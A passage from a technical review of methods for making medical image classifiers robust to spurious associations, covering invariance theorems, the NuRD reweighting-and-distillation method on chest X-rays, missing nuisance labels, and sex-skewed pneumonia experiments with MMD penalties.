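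| V causes Y | Age, BMI | Marginal for strict invariance, conditional for a milder version | Valid information about risk | Usually a loss |
| V follows from Y or its treatment | Chest drain | Conditional, if other signs don't vary with V | Large if many patients have had treatment | Gain in patients without a diagnosis |
| X causes Y, with confounding | Clinic and stroke | Marginal | What V adds to S | Gain once the association is weak enough |
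| X causes Y, with selection | Asthma and heart failure | Conditional | What V adds to S | Gain if admission policy differs enough |

### What the theorems promise at a new hospital

In Theorem 4.2, Veitch and colleagues prove that developers can find the best invariant model for the target population using only source data, if the loss is squared error or log loss and the two populations are what they call causally compatible. This means that both populations have the same causal graph, causal effects and disease prevalence, and only the confounding or selection behind the spurious association may differ.

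For anticausal prediction, the proof follows from the odds calculation in the scanner example. The risk for a patient with a shadow depends on how common the disease is and on how much more often sick patients have shadows than healthy ones. If both stay the same, so does the risk. For causal prediction with selection, the theorem requires a purely spurious association and no confounding. With confounding, it requires that there is no selection and that the effects add up, as in the stroke table, where high blood pressure adds 20 percentage points at either clinic. If high blood pressure did more harm in the poorer district, its average effect would depend on the mix of patients, and the source data might not show its effect elsewhere.

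The theorem compares invariant models only with each other, so it doesn't imply that the best of them will beat the unrestricted model at a particular hospital.

The assumption of fixed prevalence often fails in medicine. If the disease affects 10% of patients at the new hospital instead of 50%, a patient with a shadow has a 31% risk, but the invariant model still predicts 80%. It ranks patients in the same order as before, and a hospital that knows its prevalence can correct the predicted odds. Large differences in prevalence are common. In the data that Pedersen and colleagues used, 3.1% of the NIH training images showed a pneumothorax, compared with 10.4% of the NIH test images and 0.4% of images from a Spanish hospital.

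Butler and colleagues give several reasons for such differences. Hospital patients have usually been referred by a family doctor and are sicker than those in primary care. Official definitions also change, as when new criteria for sepsis replaced signs of inflammation with signs of organ failure. Finally, the theorem assumes that prevalence stays the same when the association changes, but an event that weakens a spurious association often changes prevalence too. If age links the choice of hospital to pneumonia, for example, a hospital with younger patients will probably have both a different association and less pneumonia.

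Suppose the conditions of Theorem 4.2 hold, the association is purely spurious, mixed features add nothing to S once V is known, and every value of V occurs with both sick and healthy patients. Then, by Theorem 4.4, the best invariant model has the smallest possible worst-case loss over all causally compatible targets. This is because any model that uses V to do better at the source will do worse at some target where the association is reversed. The guarantee fails in general when mixed features carry useful information, as with the lesion that only scanner A could show.

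Judging models by their worst case is cautious. In the scanner example, if a hospital were sure that r would stay between 0.8 and 0.9, the unrestricted model's yes-or-no answers would serve it at least as well as the restricted model's.

A further gap lies between the independences and what they stand for. Theorem 3.2 says that strict invariance implies an independence, and Fawkes and Evans prove that the reverse does not hold. Imagine a model that flags a random half of patients only if they are on scanner A, and the other half only if they are on scanner B. It flags 50% on each scanner, among the sick and the healthy alike, so it passes both tests, yet every patient's result depends on the scanner. (Nobody would build this model, but passing the test sets no limit on how many predictions would change.)

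### A test on product reviews

Veitch and colleagues tested the theory on text, where they could alter V directly. In one experiment, a language model predicted whether a product review gave a high or low rating. V was an artificial suffix added to common words such as "the" and made to correlate with the rating. This is anticausal prediction, because the reviewer's opinion shapes the text. With a penalty for conditional independence, switching the suffix changed as few as 1.4% of predictions. With the mismatched penalty for marginal independence, it changed at least 2.8%, and strong versions of that penalty greatly reduced accuracy.

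They then let V be the sentiment of real reviews and swapped positive and negative adjectives. One task was to predict whether readers found a review helpful, which is causal because readers judge the text. The other was to predict whether the product was in the clothing category, which is anticausal. The matching penalty made predictions less sensitive to the swaps in both tasks. In the clothing task, the marginal penalty made predictions more sensitive than using no penalty. When they varied the association between sentiment and label, models with the matching penalty were also the most robust, though somewhat less accurate on the source distribution.

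This is good evidence that the choice of penalty matters. But the team had created or adjusted the associations, and it kept the labels evenly balanced in every version of the review data. The experiments met the assumption about prevalence by design, so they can't show what happens when the assumption fails.

### Finding out which graph applies

Data from the source hospital cannot settle the choice of graph because, as Jones and Glocker note, opposing causal models can fit the same data equally well. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) gives the example of sex in chest X-ray data. Men may have more positive labels because of physiology or unequal access to care. One sex may be diagnosed later, when the disease looks more severe. Or doctors may label the same condition differently in men and women, which would make the recorded Y unreliable. All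 three would lead an unrestricted model to use sex, and someone who knows the clinical setting has to find out which applies.

Butler and colleagues propose a four-stage procedure. The team first specifies what the model will predict, from which inputs and in which settings, with both clinicians and engineers present. It then draws the causal graph, adding a square node for whatever differs between hospitals and an arrow from that node to each variable it changes. Next, it checks whether enough stable information remains for a useful prediction. Finally, it chooses a method, such as removing a variable, reweighting or training for invariance.

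To draw the square node, the team must specify what will change. In the dementia example, its arrow points to the donepezil prescription and not to the biological marker, so the marker is the safer input. For skin cancer, the node stands for the clinic or doctor, whose habits determine which suspicious moles get a pen mark. Butler and colleagues also imagine a sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. The developers reweight the data, but this doesn't help because the hospitals use different monitors, which give different readings for the same patient. The remedy is to calibrate the monitors, which the developers might have realized from a graph with an arrow from the hospital to the readings.

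For each candidate V, a team using this approach can ask whether V is set before or after the diagnosis, whether changing V would change the patient's risk, and who decided which patients entered the data. The answers would distinguish a drain, a patient's age and an admission policy from one another. The team can also check whether V can be predicted from X. Jones and Glocker found that networks could identify sex with an AUROC of about 0.98 from chest X-rays, but only 0.64 from one set of retinal photographs.

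Butler and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure is limited because causal graphs are often incomplete or wrong, and some changes in how a hospital works are hard to describe formally. Their case studies also rely on argument alone, without trained models to show that the recommended choices perform better.

Experiments can reveal some mistakes in a provisional graph. Schrouff and colleagues tested one on photographs of celebrities, where Y was blond hair and V was perceived gender, and assumed that the prediction was anticausal. Balancing the data raised accuracy in the worst-off group from 31% to 67%, still well below the overall accuracy of 84%. If mixed features explained the remaining gap, a penalty for conditional independence should have helped. The penalty instead lowered accuracy in that group to 15%, which suggested that the graph had left out a second nuisance variable.

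## Pneumonia on X-rays from two hospitals: a large loss and a larger gain

Puli and colleagues used real chest X-rays to build nearly the same situation as the invented two-scanner example, where the scanner matched the diagnosis in 90% of source patients. They mixed images from two public collections, MIMIC (from a hospital in Boston) and CheXpert (from Stanford). In the training data, 90% of the pneumonia images came from MIMIC and 90% of the healthy ones from CheXpert. The test data reversed this, with 90% of the pneumonia images from CheXpert and 90% of the healthy ones from MIMIC. In both sets, half of the patients had pneumonia, so guessing would score 50%.

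The team used the border of the image, a strip of pixels outside the lungs, as V instead of the obvious choice, the hospital. The border shows no sign of pneumonia, but it contains traces of how the hospital took and processed the image. It may also reflect differences missing from both collections' records, such as two departments of one hospital using different scanners.

The model still receives the whole image. Cropping out the border would not have helped, since an unrestricted network trained on cropped images scored only 39% at the target.

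### Reweighting by the border

The team calls its method nuisance-randomized distillation, or NuRD, and its first step is reweighting. Developers can get the weights for two scanners by counting patients, but counting doesn't work for borders because hardly any two patients have the same one. Puli and colleagues train a separate network to predict pneumonia from the border alone and use its estimate in place of the count. Half of the patients are sick, so if the network estimates a 90% risk from a border, a sick patient with that border gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and a healthy one gets 0.5/0.1 = 5.

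The weighting can fail if the border network memorises its training images. It would then give every patient's true diagnosis a probability of 1, so every weight would be 0.5 and the weighting would have no effect. To prevent this, the team splits the data into five parts and calculates the weights for each part with a network trained on the other four.

A second version of the method, generative NuRD, creates new images instead of weighting existing ones. The team trains an image generator to produce an X-ray from a diagnosis and a border, then generates images from randomly paired diagnoses and borders.

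### Why reweighting is not enough

Reweighting would suffice if each feature depended on only the disease or only V. It can fail when features depend on both, and the team's two-feature simulation, described earlier, shows how. Y is 1 for sick patients and 0 for healthy ones. The first feature, X₁, is Y − V plus noise with a standard deviation of 3, and the second, X₂, is Y + V plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. V averages 0.5 in sick patients and −0.5 in healthy ones at the source, but −0.9 in sick patients and 0.9 in healthy ones at the target.

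After reweighting, V no longer helps to predict Y, but X₂ still does, because X₂ depends partly on Y. A model trained on the reweighted data will therefore rely mostly on X₂. At the source, X₂ averages 1.5 in sick patients and −0.5 in healthy ones. At the target, it averages 0.1 in sick patients and 0.9 in healthy ones, so a high value there suggests that a patient is healthy. The simulation's formulas imply that the best model trained on the reweighted data would score about 84% at the source and 46% at the target. The unrestricted network scored 84% and 39%, so reweighting alone would recover only about seven points at the target, and the model would still do worse than guessing there.

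Adding the two features cancels V but also brings in the noise from X₁. In the reweighted data, knowing V greatly improves a prediction of Y from X₂, because subtracting V from X₂ leaves almost exactly Y, but it doesn't improve a prediction from the sum. This difference suggests that the sum is safer than X₂, and the second step of NuRD, distillation, uses it. Distillation looks for a representation h(X), a summary of the image, that is as informative as possible about Y among those for which V adds nothing further.

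In practice, training can get stuck on summaries that describe only the border. These pass the test, because in the reweighted data neither the summary nor V predicts Y, but they are useless. The team therefore requires V to be unrelated to Y and h(X) taken together. The network maximises

E[log p(Y | h(X))] − λ I(Y, h(X); V)

on the reweighted data. The first term rewards accurate predictions of risk. The second subtracts λ times the mutual information between V and the pair (Y, h(X)), which is zero only if the pair is unrelated to V. To estimate it, the team trains another network, the critic, to distinguish real combinations of diagnosis, summary and border from combinations in which the border belongs to a different patient. The better the critic does, the larger the penalty.

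Reweighting has already made V and Y unrelated, so the penalty adds conditional independence, which is the appropriate condition for a scanner or a hospital. Veitch and colleagues use a penalty for the same purpose, but it compares groups of patients with the same V, so it only works when V has few values. NuRD also works when V is as complicated as a strip of pixels.

The stricter requirement can itself discard disease signal. Imagine a sign that is right for 90% of patients on scanner A and no better than a coin toss on scanner B, in images that reveal which scanner took them. A model could trust the sign on A and guess on B, and if half of the patients were on each scanner it would be right 70% of the time. The original condition allows this, since V adds nothing once the model can see both the sign and the scanner. Under the stricter one, the model can't use the sign at all and drops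 to 50%. (The probabilities come from a proof by Puli and colleagues, and the accuracies are arithmetic.)

Their main theorem covers the original condition. Like the theorem of Veitch and colleagues about new hospitals, it assumes that only the association between V and Y changes, and it doesn't compare invariant models with the unrestricted one. A summary that meets the condition never has a higher log loss than giving every patient the average risk. If one such summary contains all the information the others provide about Y once V is known, it is the best of them at every target. Developers can find it with source data alone, because it is also the most informative about Y in the reweighted data.

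### What the model lost and gained

The middle column of this table is an estimate, and the other two give measured accuracy.

| Model | Source (r = 0.9) | No association (r = 0.5, estimated) | Target (r = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 89% | 63% | 37% |
| Reweighting NuRD | 75% | 68% | 61% |
| Generative NuRD | 70% | 56% | 41% |

As before, r is the share of patients in whom V agrees with Y, which here means a pneumonia image from MIMIC or a healthy one from CheXpert. The reweighting version of NuRD lost 14 points at the source and gained 24 at the target.

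We can calculate from these results when the two models are equally accurate. If a share w of a hospital's patients resemble the source population and the rest resemble the target, this happens when 14w = 24(1 − w), which gives w = 24/38, or about 63%. Ignoring V improves accuracy if fewer than 63% of the patients follow the source pattern. This threshold corresponds to an r of about 0.6, compared with 0.8 in the two-scanner example, so here the association has to weaken further before the invariant model is as accurate as the other model.

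If the association merely vanishes, half of the patients resemble each population, and each model's accuracy is the average of its two scores. The unrestricted model would then score 63% and NuRD 68%, a gain of 5 points. Puli and colleagues also measured an accuracy of 68% for NuRD on held-out source images weighted so that V and Y were unrelated, which supports the second figure. If the association only weakens from 90% to 80%, the same calculation gives about 82% for the unrestricted model and 73% for NuRD, so such a hospital would be better off with the unrestricted model.

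Generative NuRD lost 19 points at the source and gained only 4 at the target, where it still did worse than guessing. It scored 90% on its own generated images, so the problem was probably the images. The team suggests that the generator may have made too little use of the border, or that its images were too unlike real X-rays for a model trained on them to work on real ones.

Reweighting NuRD did not ignore the hospital completely. *Learning Invariant Representations with Missing Data* (Goldstein, Puli and colleagues, 2021) proves that, under the same assumptions about what changes, a model that satisfies conditional independence performs equally well in every target population. NuRD scored 75% in one population and 61% in the other. That works out to about 77% accuracy for patients who fitted the source pattern and 59% for those who went against it. The unrestricted model's figures are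 roughly 95% and 30%, so NuRD reduced the gap from about 65 percentage points to about 18.

One possible reason is that the border doesn't capture everything that differs between the hospitals. Another is imperfect training, which must have played a part in the two-feature simulation, where the team knew V exactly. There, the sum of the two features would score about 63% at both the source and the target, but the trained network scored 71% at the source and 58% at the target. A larger λ might help, but when the team raised it from 1 to 5 in that simulation and in an experiment with bird photographs, some training runs ended close to 50% accuracy. They advise using the largest λ at which training remains stable.

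### How much weight the experiment can bear

The team shrank the images to 32 × 32 pixels, which leaves little of the faint shadowing that radiologists look for. Puli and colleagues say that both models are too inaccurate for clinical use. I would not take the 14 points as the accuracy a good pneumonia detector would lose through invariance, since a model trained on clearer images of the lungs would rely less on the hospital.

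The test set contained 400 images. The published standard errors, of about one point, measure variation across ten training runs but not the uncertainty from which images were in the test set. A standard calculation for two classifiers with these scores on 400 images puts the gain at the target between about 17 and 31 points. That range implies a break-even share between 55% and 69%, and a gain between 1.5 and 8.5 points when the association vanishes. The evidence for a benefit under a full reversal is therefore strong, but the estimated 5-point gain when the association vanishes is much less certain.

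The team constructed that reversal. A hospital's association with pneumonia may well weaken or disappear elsewhere, but there is no particular reason to expect it to flip from 90% to 10%. The team also tested milder changes, including r = 0.5 and r = 0.3, and found that the unrestricted model's accuracy fell quickly as the association moved away from its value in the training data, while NuRD's did not. But every test image came from one of the two collections that supplied the training images, with the same share of pneumonia. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of changing the association, and does not show how either model would do at a third hospital with different machines and patients.

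We also don't know how well a model could do without any shortcut. Measuring that would require data in which only the disease was related to the diagnosis, and the collections don't record enough to assemble such data. We therefore can't tell how much of the 14-point loss came from losing information valid only at the source and how much came from disease signal that NuRD discarded.

The team also tested NuRD on bird photographs, where the task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds and V was the background. The background matched the bird in 90% of photographs at the source and 10% at the target. The unrestricted model scored 91% at the source and 66% at the target, while NuRD scored 85% and 83%. For these photographs, the team could also train a model on balanced data, which scored 90% at the target, 7 points above NuRD. NuRD seems to lose little accuracy when there is no link between background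 and bird to remove. In a test where the two were unrelated from the start and the team gave NuRD a constant in place of V, it scored 88% and the unrestricted model 89%.

*Nuisances via Negativa* (Puli, Joshi and colleagues, 2022) later repeated the X-ray design under better conditions, though it shares its first author with the original study and so is not an independent replication. It again mixed MIMIC and CheXpert with a 90% association that reversed at the target. The images were 224 × 224 pixels, V was the hospital itself, and the models had to detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. At the target, the unrestricted model scored 65.3% and NuRD 81.7%. The main comparison covers only the target, so it confirms a gain of 16 points there but doesn't measure any loss of accuracy on data where the association hasn't reversed.

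The team switched from pneumonia to enlarged hearts because models detected pneumonia poorly even when V was known. An enlarged heart is visible by its shape and size, which may be why even the unrestricted model stayed above 50% when the association reversed, although the sharper images could also explain it.

### When V is missing

NuRD and similar methods require the value of V for every training patient. Every X-ray has a border, but other nuisance variables, such as a second illness or the patient's ethnicity, are often missing from health records. Goldstein and colleagues prove that applying the independence penalty only to patients whose V is known can lead to rejecting a model that is invariant in the whole population or accepting one that isn't.

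An invented example shows the first kind of failure. A model flags 40 of the 50 sick patients on each of two scanners, A and B, so it treats the scanners alike. Suppose the scanner is recorded for every flagged patient on A but for only a fifth of everyone else. Among the patients with a known scanner, the model flags 40 of 42 on A (95%) and 8 of 10 on B (80%). A penalty calculated from these patients would discourage the developers from choosing a model that had nothing wrong with it.

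Goldstein and colleagues derive three ways to estimate the penalty for the whole population:

- Weight each patient with a known V by one divided by the probability that the records include it, which a separate model estimates from X and Y.
- Predict V from X and Y, and use the predicted probability for everyone.
- Combine the two, in what statisticians call a doubly robust estimator, which is correct if either of the two auxiliary models is.

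All three assume that, among patients with the same X and Y, whether V is missing doesn't depend on V itself. This would fail if V were depression and depressed patients were less willing to answer the question than other patients with the same X and Y. The first and third also require every kind of patient to have some chance of having V recorded.

One experiment used handwritten digits on textured backgrounds. The texture was V, and its association with the digit was different in the target data. A network without a penalty scored 13% on the target data. Penalising only the cases with a known V raised the score to 63%, though it varied widely between runs. Predicting the missing values of V gave 73% and the doubly robust estimator gave 72%, both close to the 74% achieved with complete data.

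The results on real patients were much less striking. The task was to predict from MIMIC's intensive-care records whether a patient would stay longer than two and a half days. V was whether the record described the patient as white, and the team hid it for about 80% of the patients who were not male. Target accuracy was 64% without a penalty and only 66% with a penalty and V known for every patient. Predicting the missing values of V also gave 66%, while penalising only the cases where V was known brought no improvement. The doubly robust estimator did worse than no penalty, at 62%, because its estimates fluctuated too much during training.

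Part of this instability would remain even with complete data, because the penalty is noisy whenever a batch contains few patients who go against the trend. Goldstein and colleagues used batches of 1,500 digits and 4,000 patients, which they describe as large. They recommend trying all three estimators and comparing them on validation data. They didn't test the estimators on X-rays or with NuRD's own penalty.

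If nobody recorded V, the diagnoses and images alone cannot replace it. Puli, Joshi and colleagues prove that any learning method will, in some situations, do no better than chance on one of the target populations, even though a model exists that is 90% accurate on all of them. Two sets of populations that need opposite models can produce identical training data, so the developers need outside knowledge.

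That knowledge can be about the disease instead of V. Developers who know where the heart is can blank out the centre of each X-ray and train a network on what remains. Any remaining ability to predict cardiomegaly presumably comes from shortcuts, and the network's predictions can supply the weights for NuRD. With a 196-pixel square blanked out, the NuRD model scored 78.7% at the target, compared with 81.7% when the hospital was known. Shuffling small patches of the image, which destroys the heart's outline but keeps its texture, gave 77.0%. But random cropping, which often leaves the heart visible, gave 59.9%, below the unrestricted model's 65.3%.

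## Pneumonia and patient sex: when the training method causes the loss

A chest X-ray contains information about the patient as well as the hospital. In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) trained networks to predict personal attributes from the image alone. The networks predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.96 among 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure, and 1.00 after rounding in MIMIC and CheXpert. They also predicted whether a patient had a BMI of 30 or more (0.91) and, less reliably, whether a patient was Black (0.66).

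The team then built training sets in which one attribute coincided completely with the disease, so that, for example, all patients of one sex had it and none of the other sex did. The disease was heart failure in the respiratory patients and pneumonia in the two public collections. The test patients came from the same collections, but their sex or other attribute was unrelated to the disease. For comparison, the team trained a second network on a training set of similar size without this skew.

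| Data | Disease | AUROC after unskewed training | AUROC after training skewed by sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory failure patients | Heart failure | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| MIMIC | Pneumonia | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| CheXpert | Pneumonia | 0.82 | 0.63 |

Skewing the data by age, BMI, race, insurance or marital status also lowered the AUROC. Only skewing by pacemaker status made no clear difference, and few patients had a pacemaker.

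Reweighting cannot help when V and Y coincide completely, because there are no patients who break the pattern to give more weight to. Jabbour and colleagues therefore took their features from another disease. They first trained a network on all 14 findings labelled in MIMIC and CheXpert, then on pneumonia in their own respiratory patients, where pneumonia was unrelated to the attribute. Finally, they retrained only the last layer, which combines 1,024 features into one prediction, on the skewed heart failure data. They reasoned that clinicians look for some of the same signs, such as fluid in the lungs, in both diseases.

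This raised the AUROC on unskewed patients from 0.66 to 0.84 when the skew was by age, from 0.55 to 0.78 when it was by BMI, and from 0.59 to 0.73 when it was by sex. The standard network's 0.59 for sex differs from the 0.66 in the table, which comes from a separate comparison. The test set had only 111 patients, so the 95% confidence interval for the 0.73 is wide, from 0.62 to 0.83.

The network still relied on sex. Its heart failure score predicted the patient's sex with an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.92 for the standard network. The pneumonia step added almost nothing in this case, since pre-training on the public collections alone gave 0.72. In another experiment, the team used slight image blurring as V so that they could vary how easy V was to detect. The remedy matched unskewed training (0.82) when the difference in blurring was subtlest, but reached only 0.69 when it was most obvious.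 The remedy also lost most of its benefit when the pneumonia data were strongly skewed as well.

All these tests used patients in whom sex and the disease were unrelated, so they measure the gain from ignoring sex but not the loss in the source population. If sex and disease coincide completely in the source population, sex alone predicts the disease perfectly, and no model can do better by ignoring it.

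### Why equal flagging rates force errors

Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, made the association between sex and pneumonia strong but incomplete, and tested on source patients too. They took X-rays from CheXpert that showed either pneumonia or no abnormality, and left out most of the women without pneumonia. In the resulting data, 90% of the women, 10% of the men and 30% of patients overall had pneumonia, which implies that 25% of the patients were women. A thousand such patients would consist of 225 women with pneumonia, 25 healthy women, 75 men with pneumonia and 675 healthy men.

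Suppose that developers demand marginal independence on these data. A model that gives yes-or-no answers must then flag the same share of women as of men. Call this share q. Since 90% of the women are sick, a model that flags a share q of them is wrong about at least |0.9 − q| of them, however well it chooses whom to flag. It is likewise wrong about at least |q − 0.1| of the men. The overall error is therefore at least

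0.25 × |0.9 − q| + 0.75 × |q − 0.1|

For q between 0.1 and 0.9, this equals 0.15 + 0.5q, which has a minimum of 0.20 at q = 0.1. Any q outside that range gives an error above 0.20. So the model must be wrong about at least 20% of patients, even if the image reveals the disease perfectly. A model that ignored the lungs and flagged every woman would be wrong about only 10%.

The constrained model that reaches this minimum flags 10% of each sex. It finds all 75 sick men but misses 200 of the 225 sick women. The constraint was meant to make the model ignore sex, but it makes the model treat sick men and sick women very differently. The model would keep missing sick women at a hospital where pneumonia is equally common in both sexes, even though a perfect model would satisfy marginal independence there.

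A similar limit applies to AUROC. Marginal independence lets us rescale the scores to spread evenly from 0 to 1 in each sex. At best, sick women then occupy the top 90% of the women's scores, with an average of 0.55, and sick men the top 10% of the men's, with an average of 0.95. Three quarters of the sick are women, so the average over all sick patients is 0.65. This average also equals 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × AUROC, because a sick patient outranks, on average, half of the other sick patients and a share of the healthy ones equal to the AUROC. The AUROC can therefore be at most 0.71.

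### Reweighting first

Makar and colleagues still require marginal independence, but in data reweighted by the usual factor, P(Y)P(V)/P(Y,V).

| Group | Patients | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with pneumonia | 225 | 0.33 | 75 |
| Healthy women | 25 | 7 | 175 |
| Men with pneumonia | 75 | 3 | 225 |
| Healthy men | 675 | 0.78 | 525 |

In the weighted data, 30% of each sex has pneumonia. A perfect model flags 30% of the women and 30% of the men, so marginal independence no longer requires any errors.

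The penalty then discourages differences between the sexes in the network's internal representation of the image, φ(X). The team measures these differences with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the distance that Veitch and colleagues also use. Imagine trying out many functions of the representation and comparing each function's average in women with its average in men. The MMD is the largest gap that any of the allowed functions produces:

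MMD(P, Q) = max over ω in Ω of (E_P[ω(Z)] − E_Q[ω(Z)])

Here P and Q are the distributions of the representation in women and in men, Z is a representation drawn from one of them, and Ω is the set of allowed functions.

Nobody has to search through the functions one by one. With the set that the team chose, the squared MMD can be calculated from the similarity k between pairs of patients, which is 1 for identical representations and approaches 0 as they move apart:

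MMD² = average k(woman, woman) + average k(man, man) − 2 × average k(woman, man)

If two patients of the same sex resemble each other no more than two patients of opposite sexes do, the terms cancel and MMD² is 0. If the sexes form two tight and distant clusters, MMD² is close to 2. All the averages use the patient weights. Training minimises the weighted prediction error plus α × MMD², where α sets the strength of the penalty.

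A network can reduce the MMD on its training images without reducing it on new ones. To guard against this, the team measures the MMD on five sets of validation data, rejects any model whose average differs significantly from zero, and picks the most accurate of the rest. With only five measurements, though, a model that still depends moderately on sex could pass.

### Why a penalty can improve accuracy

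With unlimited data, reweighting would be enough under the team's assumptions, because the best model for the weighted population would use only signs of the disease. With limited data, reweighting has a drawback because it relies heavily on a few patients. Here the 25 healthy women count as 175, and by a standard formula for effective sample size, the 1,000 weighted patients are equivalent to only about 430 equally weighted ones.

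The penalty helps by ruling out models that rely on differences between the sexes, so the network has fewer ways to fit accidental patterns. It doesn't rule out the best invariant model, because that model's representation has the same distribution in both sexes once the data are weighted. Makar and colleagues call this reduction in the set of possible models a free lunch.

They work out the effect for a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the results. Let Δ be the difference between the average features of women and men in the weighted population. If the MMD is at most τ, the component of the model's coefficient vector along Δ has size at most τ/‖Δ‖. At τ = 0, the model can't use that direction at all.

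The team then compares upper bounds on how well each family of models can fit random labels, a standard measure of the risk of overfitting. For n patients and coefficients of total size at most A, the bounds are

- without the penalty: A√(B₁² + B₂²)/√n
- with the penalty: (A·B₁ + τB₂/‖Δ‖)/√n

B₂ is the largest size a patient's features can have in the direction of Δ, and B₁ is their largest size in all other directions. If B₁ and B₂ are equal and τ is zero, the penalty lowers the bound by a factor of √2, as doubling the number of patients would. The benefit is greatest when V changes much of the image. But these are upper bounds for linear models, so they explain how a penalty could help a deep network but don't prove that it does.

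Without reweighting, making the model robust reduces its accuracy. In the skewed data, the best invariant model's predictions differ between women and men because far more of the women are sick. Makar and colleagues prove for the linear case that pushing the penalty below a certain positive level in such data excludes this model.

They also tested the idea on constructed photographs of birds, with the background as V. They first selected clear backgrounds and ran 20 simulations in which bird and background were unrelated from the start. The penalised networks did better than the others, as expected from the argument. With the full set of backgrounds, which included lakes that mostly reflected the surrounding trees, no method had a clear advantage on data where bird and background were unrelated.

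### The results on chest X-rays

In the X-ray experiment, the source test set had the same skew as the training data. In the target test set, half of the patients of each sex had pneumonia, which removed the association between sex and pneumonia but did not reverse it. The table gives the average AUROC over five runs, with standard errors in brackets.

| Training method | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
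| Reweighting and penalty | 0.85 (0.007) | 0.75 (0.006) |
| Reweighting alone | 0.86 (0.010) | 0.69 (0.019) |
| Penalty for marginal independence, no reweighting | 0.75 (0.033) | 0.70 (0.013) |
| Penalty for conditional independence, no reweighting | 0.73 (0.050) | 0.71 (0.024) |
| Standard training | 0.71 (0.063) | 0.62 (0.066) |
| REx | 0.60 (0.038) | 0.57 (0.036) |

REx, or risk extrapolation, penalises differences in prediction error between groups, here without reweighting.

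The first and third rows show the loss that an unsuitable constraint can cause. Both models had a penalty for marginal independence, but the one trained on unweighted data scored ten points lower at the source and five points lower at the target. Its source score of 0.75 is only about one standard error above 0.71, the theoretical maximum for exact marginal independence. The lower target score is better evidence of lost disease signal than the lower source score, because using sex can improve a model's score at the source but not at the target.

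Conditional independence is also appropriate here and needs no reweighting. Makar and colleagues suspect that the conditional penalty did worse than the weighted one because it is noisy in small batches. Only 2.5% of these patients are healthy women, so two out of three batches of 16 would contain none. In the team's bird experiment, the conditional penalty was far less accurate than the weighted one at that batch size. On the X-rays, its target score is only four points lower, and the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 points, so the two penalties may be equally good there.

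The comparison with standard training needs more caution. The standard error of 0.063 implies a standard deviation of about 0.14 between runs, and the standard network's average AUROC of 0.71 is suspiciously low. In the source population, 72% of all pairs of a sick and a healthy patient consist of a sick woman and a healthy man, and another 27% consist of two patients of the same sex. A model that used only the patient's sex would rank the first kind correctly and the second at chance, for an AUROC of 0.86. Networks can identify sex almost perfectly in CheXpert, so the standard network had evidently not learned to use this shortcut fully, perhaps because the team trained every X-ray model for only ten rounds.

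The table therefore doesn't show that a model can ignore sex without losing accuracy, or that doing so raises accuracy by 14 points at the source. A model that ranked every woman above every man, and ordered patients of the same sex with an AUROC of 0.75 (the penalised model's score at the target), would reach 0.72 + 0.27 × 0.75, or about 0.92, at the source. The penalised model would score seven points lower there than a well-trained unrestricted model of this kind.

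Even this understates how much accuracy a model would lose by ignoring sex completely. A model that satisfied conditional independence would have the same AUROC in both populations, but the penalised model's AUROC fell from 0.85 at the source to 0.75 at the target, so part of its source performance came from sex. Makar and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves some dependence on V. The evidence for a gain at the target is firmer. Adding the penalty to reweighting raised the AUROC there by six points, about three standard errors, though the five runs used different splits of one dataset.

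### Which part of the loss is avoidable

Makar and colleagues argue that invariance need not lower accuracy, and that a trade-off arises when the penalty conflicts with the causal graph. They study settings in which a model could reach the best possible accuracy on the source data without the shortcut. This is plausible for birds, because a clear photograph shows enough of a gull to identify it without the water behind it.

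The argument holds only if the image determines whether the patient has the disease. The team's formal assumption is weaker: the features through which the disease affects the image can be recovered exactly from it. This is enough to make the best model for the weighted population invariant, but not enough to make that model as accurate at the source as one that also uses sex. For that, sex must add no information about the disease once those features are known, which in these data means that the features must determine the disease. The team's bound on how much a model's error can grow at a new hospital explicitly assumes this, since it requires that the disease can be calculated from the representation.

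A chest X-ray rarely settles whether a patient has pneumonia. Jabbour and colleagues note that X-ray findings in acute respiratory failure can be non-specific, and in their own dataset at least two clinicians labelled each patient using the hospital chart as well as the image. Suppose an image is equally likely in patients with and without pneumonia. In the skewed CheXpert data, a woman with this image has a 90% risk of pneumonia and a man has a 10% risk, while an invariant model trained on the weighted data predicts 30% for both. A model that ignores sex cannot keep this difference, however it is trained, so choosing the right penalty avoids only part of the loss of accuracy.

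### Newer tests

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compares several methods on one task, detecting pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in CheXpert. Sex was again V, and it matched the diagnosis in 95% of training patients. Disentanglement methods divide the network's representation into two halves, one that predicts the disease and one that predicts sex, and penalise any statistical relation between them. They differ in how they measure that relation. Rebalancing shows the network the rare combinations of sex and disease more often.

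| Training method | AUROC, original test set | AUROC, association reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Rebalancing alone | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Adversary | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Adversary and rebalancing | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| MMD | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| MMD and rebalancing | 0.82 | 0.77 |

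Distance correlation, like mutual information, is zero only if two quantities are unrelated. Used alone, it hardly helped when the association reversed, but with rebalancing it was among the best methods. This fits the argument for correcting the skew first. Rebalancing alone did nearly as well and took two minutes to train, compared with 52 for mutual information. Removing more of the information about sex made little difference to diagnostic performance. A simple classifier recovered sex from the disease half of the representation with 67% accuracy after rebalancing alone and 54% after adding distance correlation, but the AUROCs differed by at most one point.

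The poor results for MMD do not count against Makar and colleagues' method. Müller and Berens use MMD to compare the two halves of the representation, whereas Makar and colleagues use it to compare women with men. The two halves can have identical distributions and still be closely related. If one were an exact copy of the other, their MMD would be zero.

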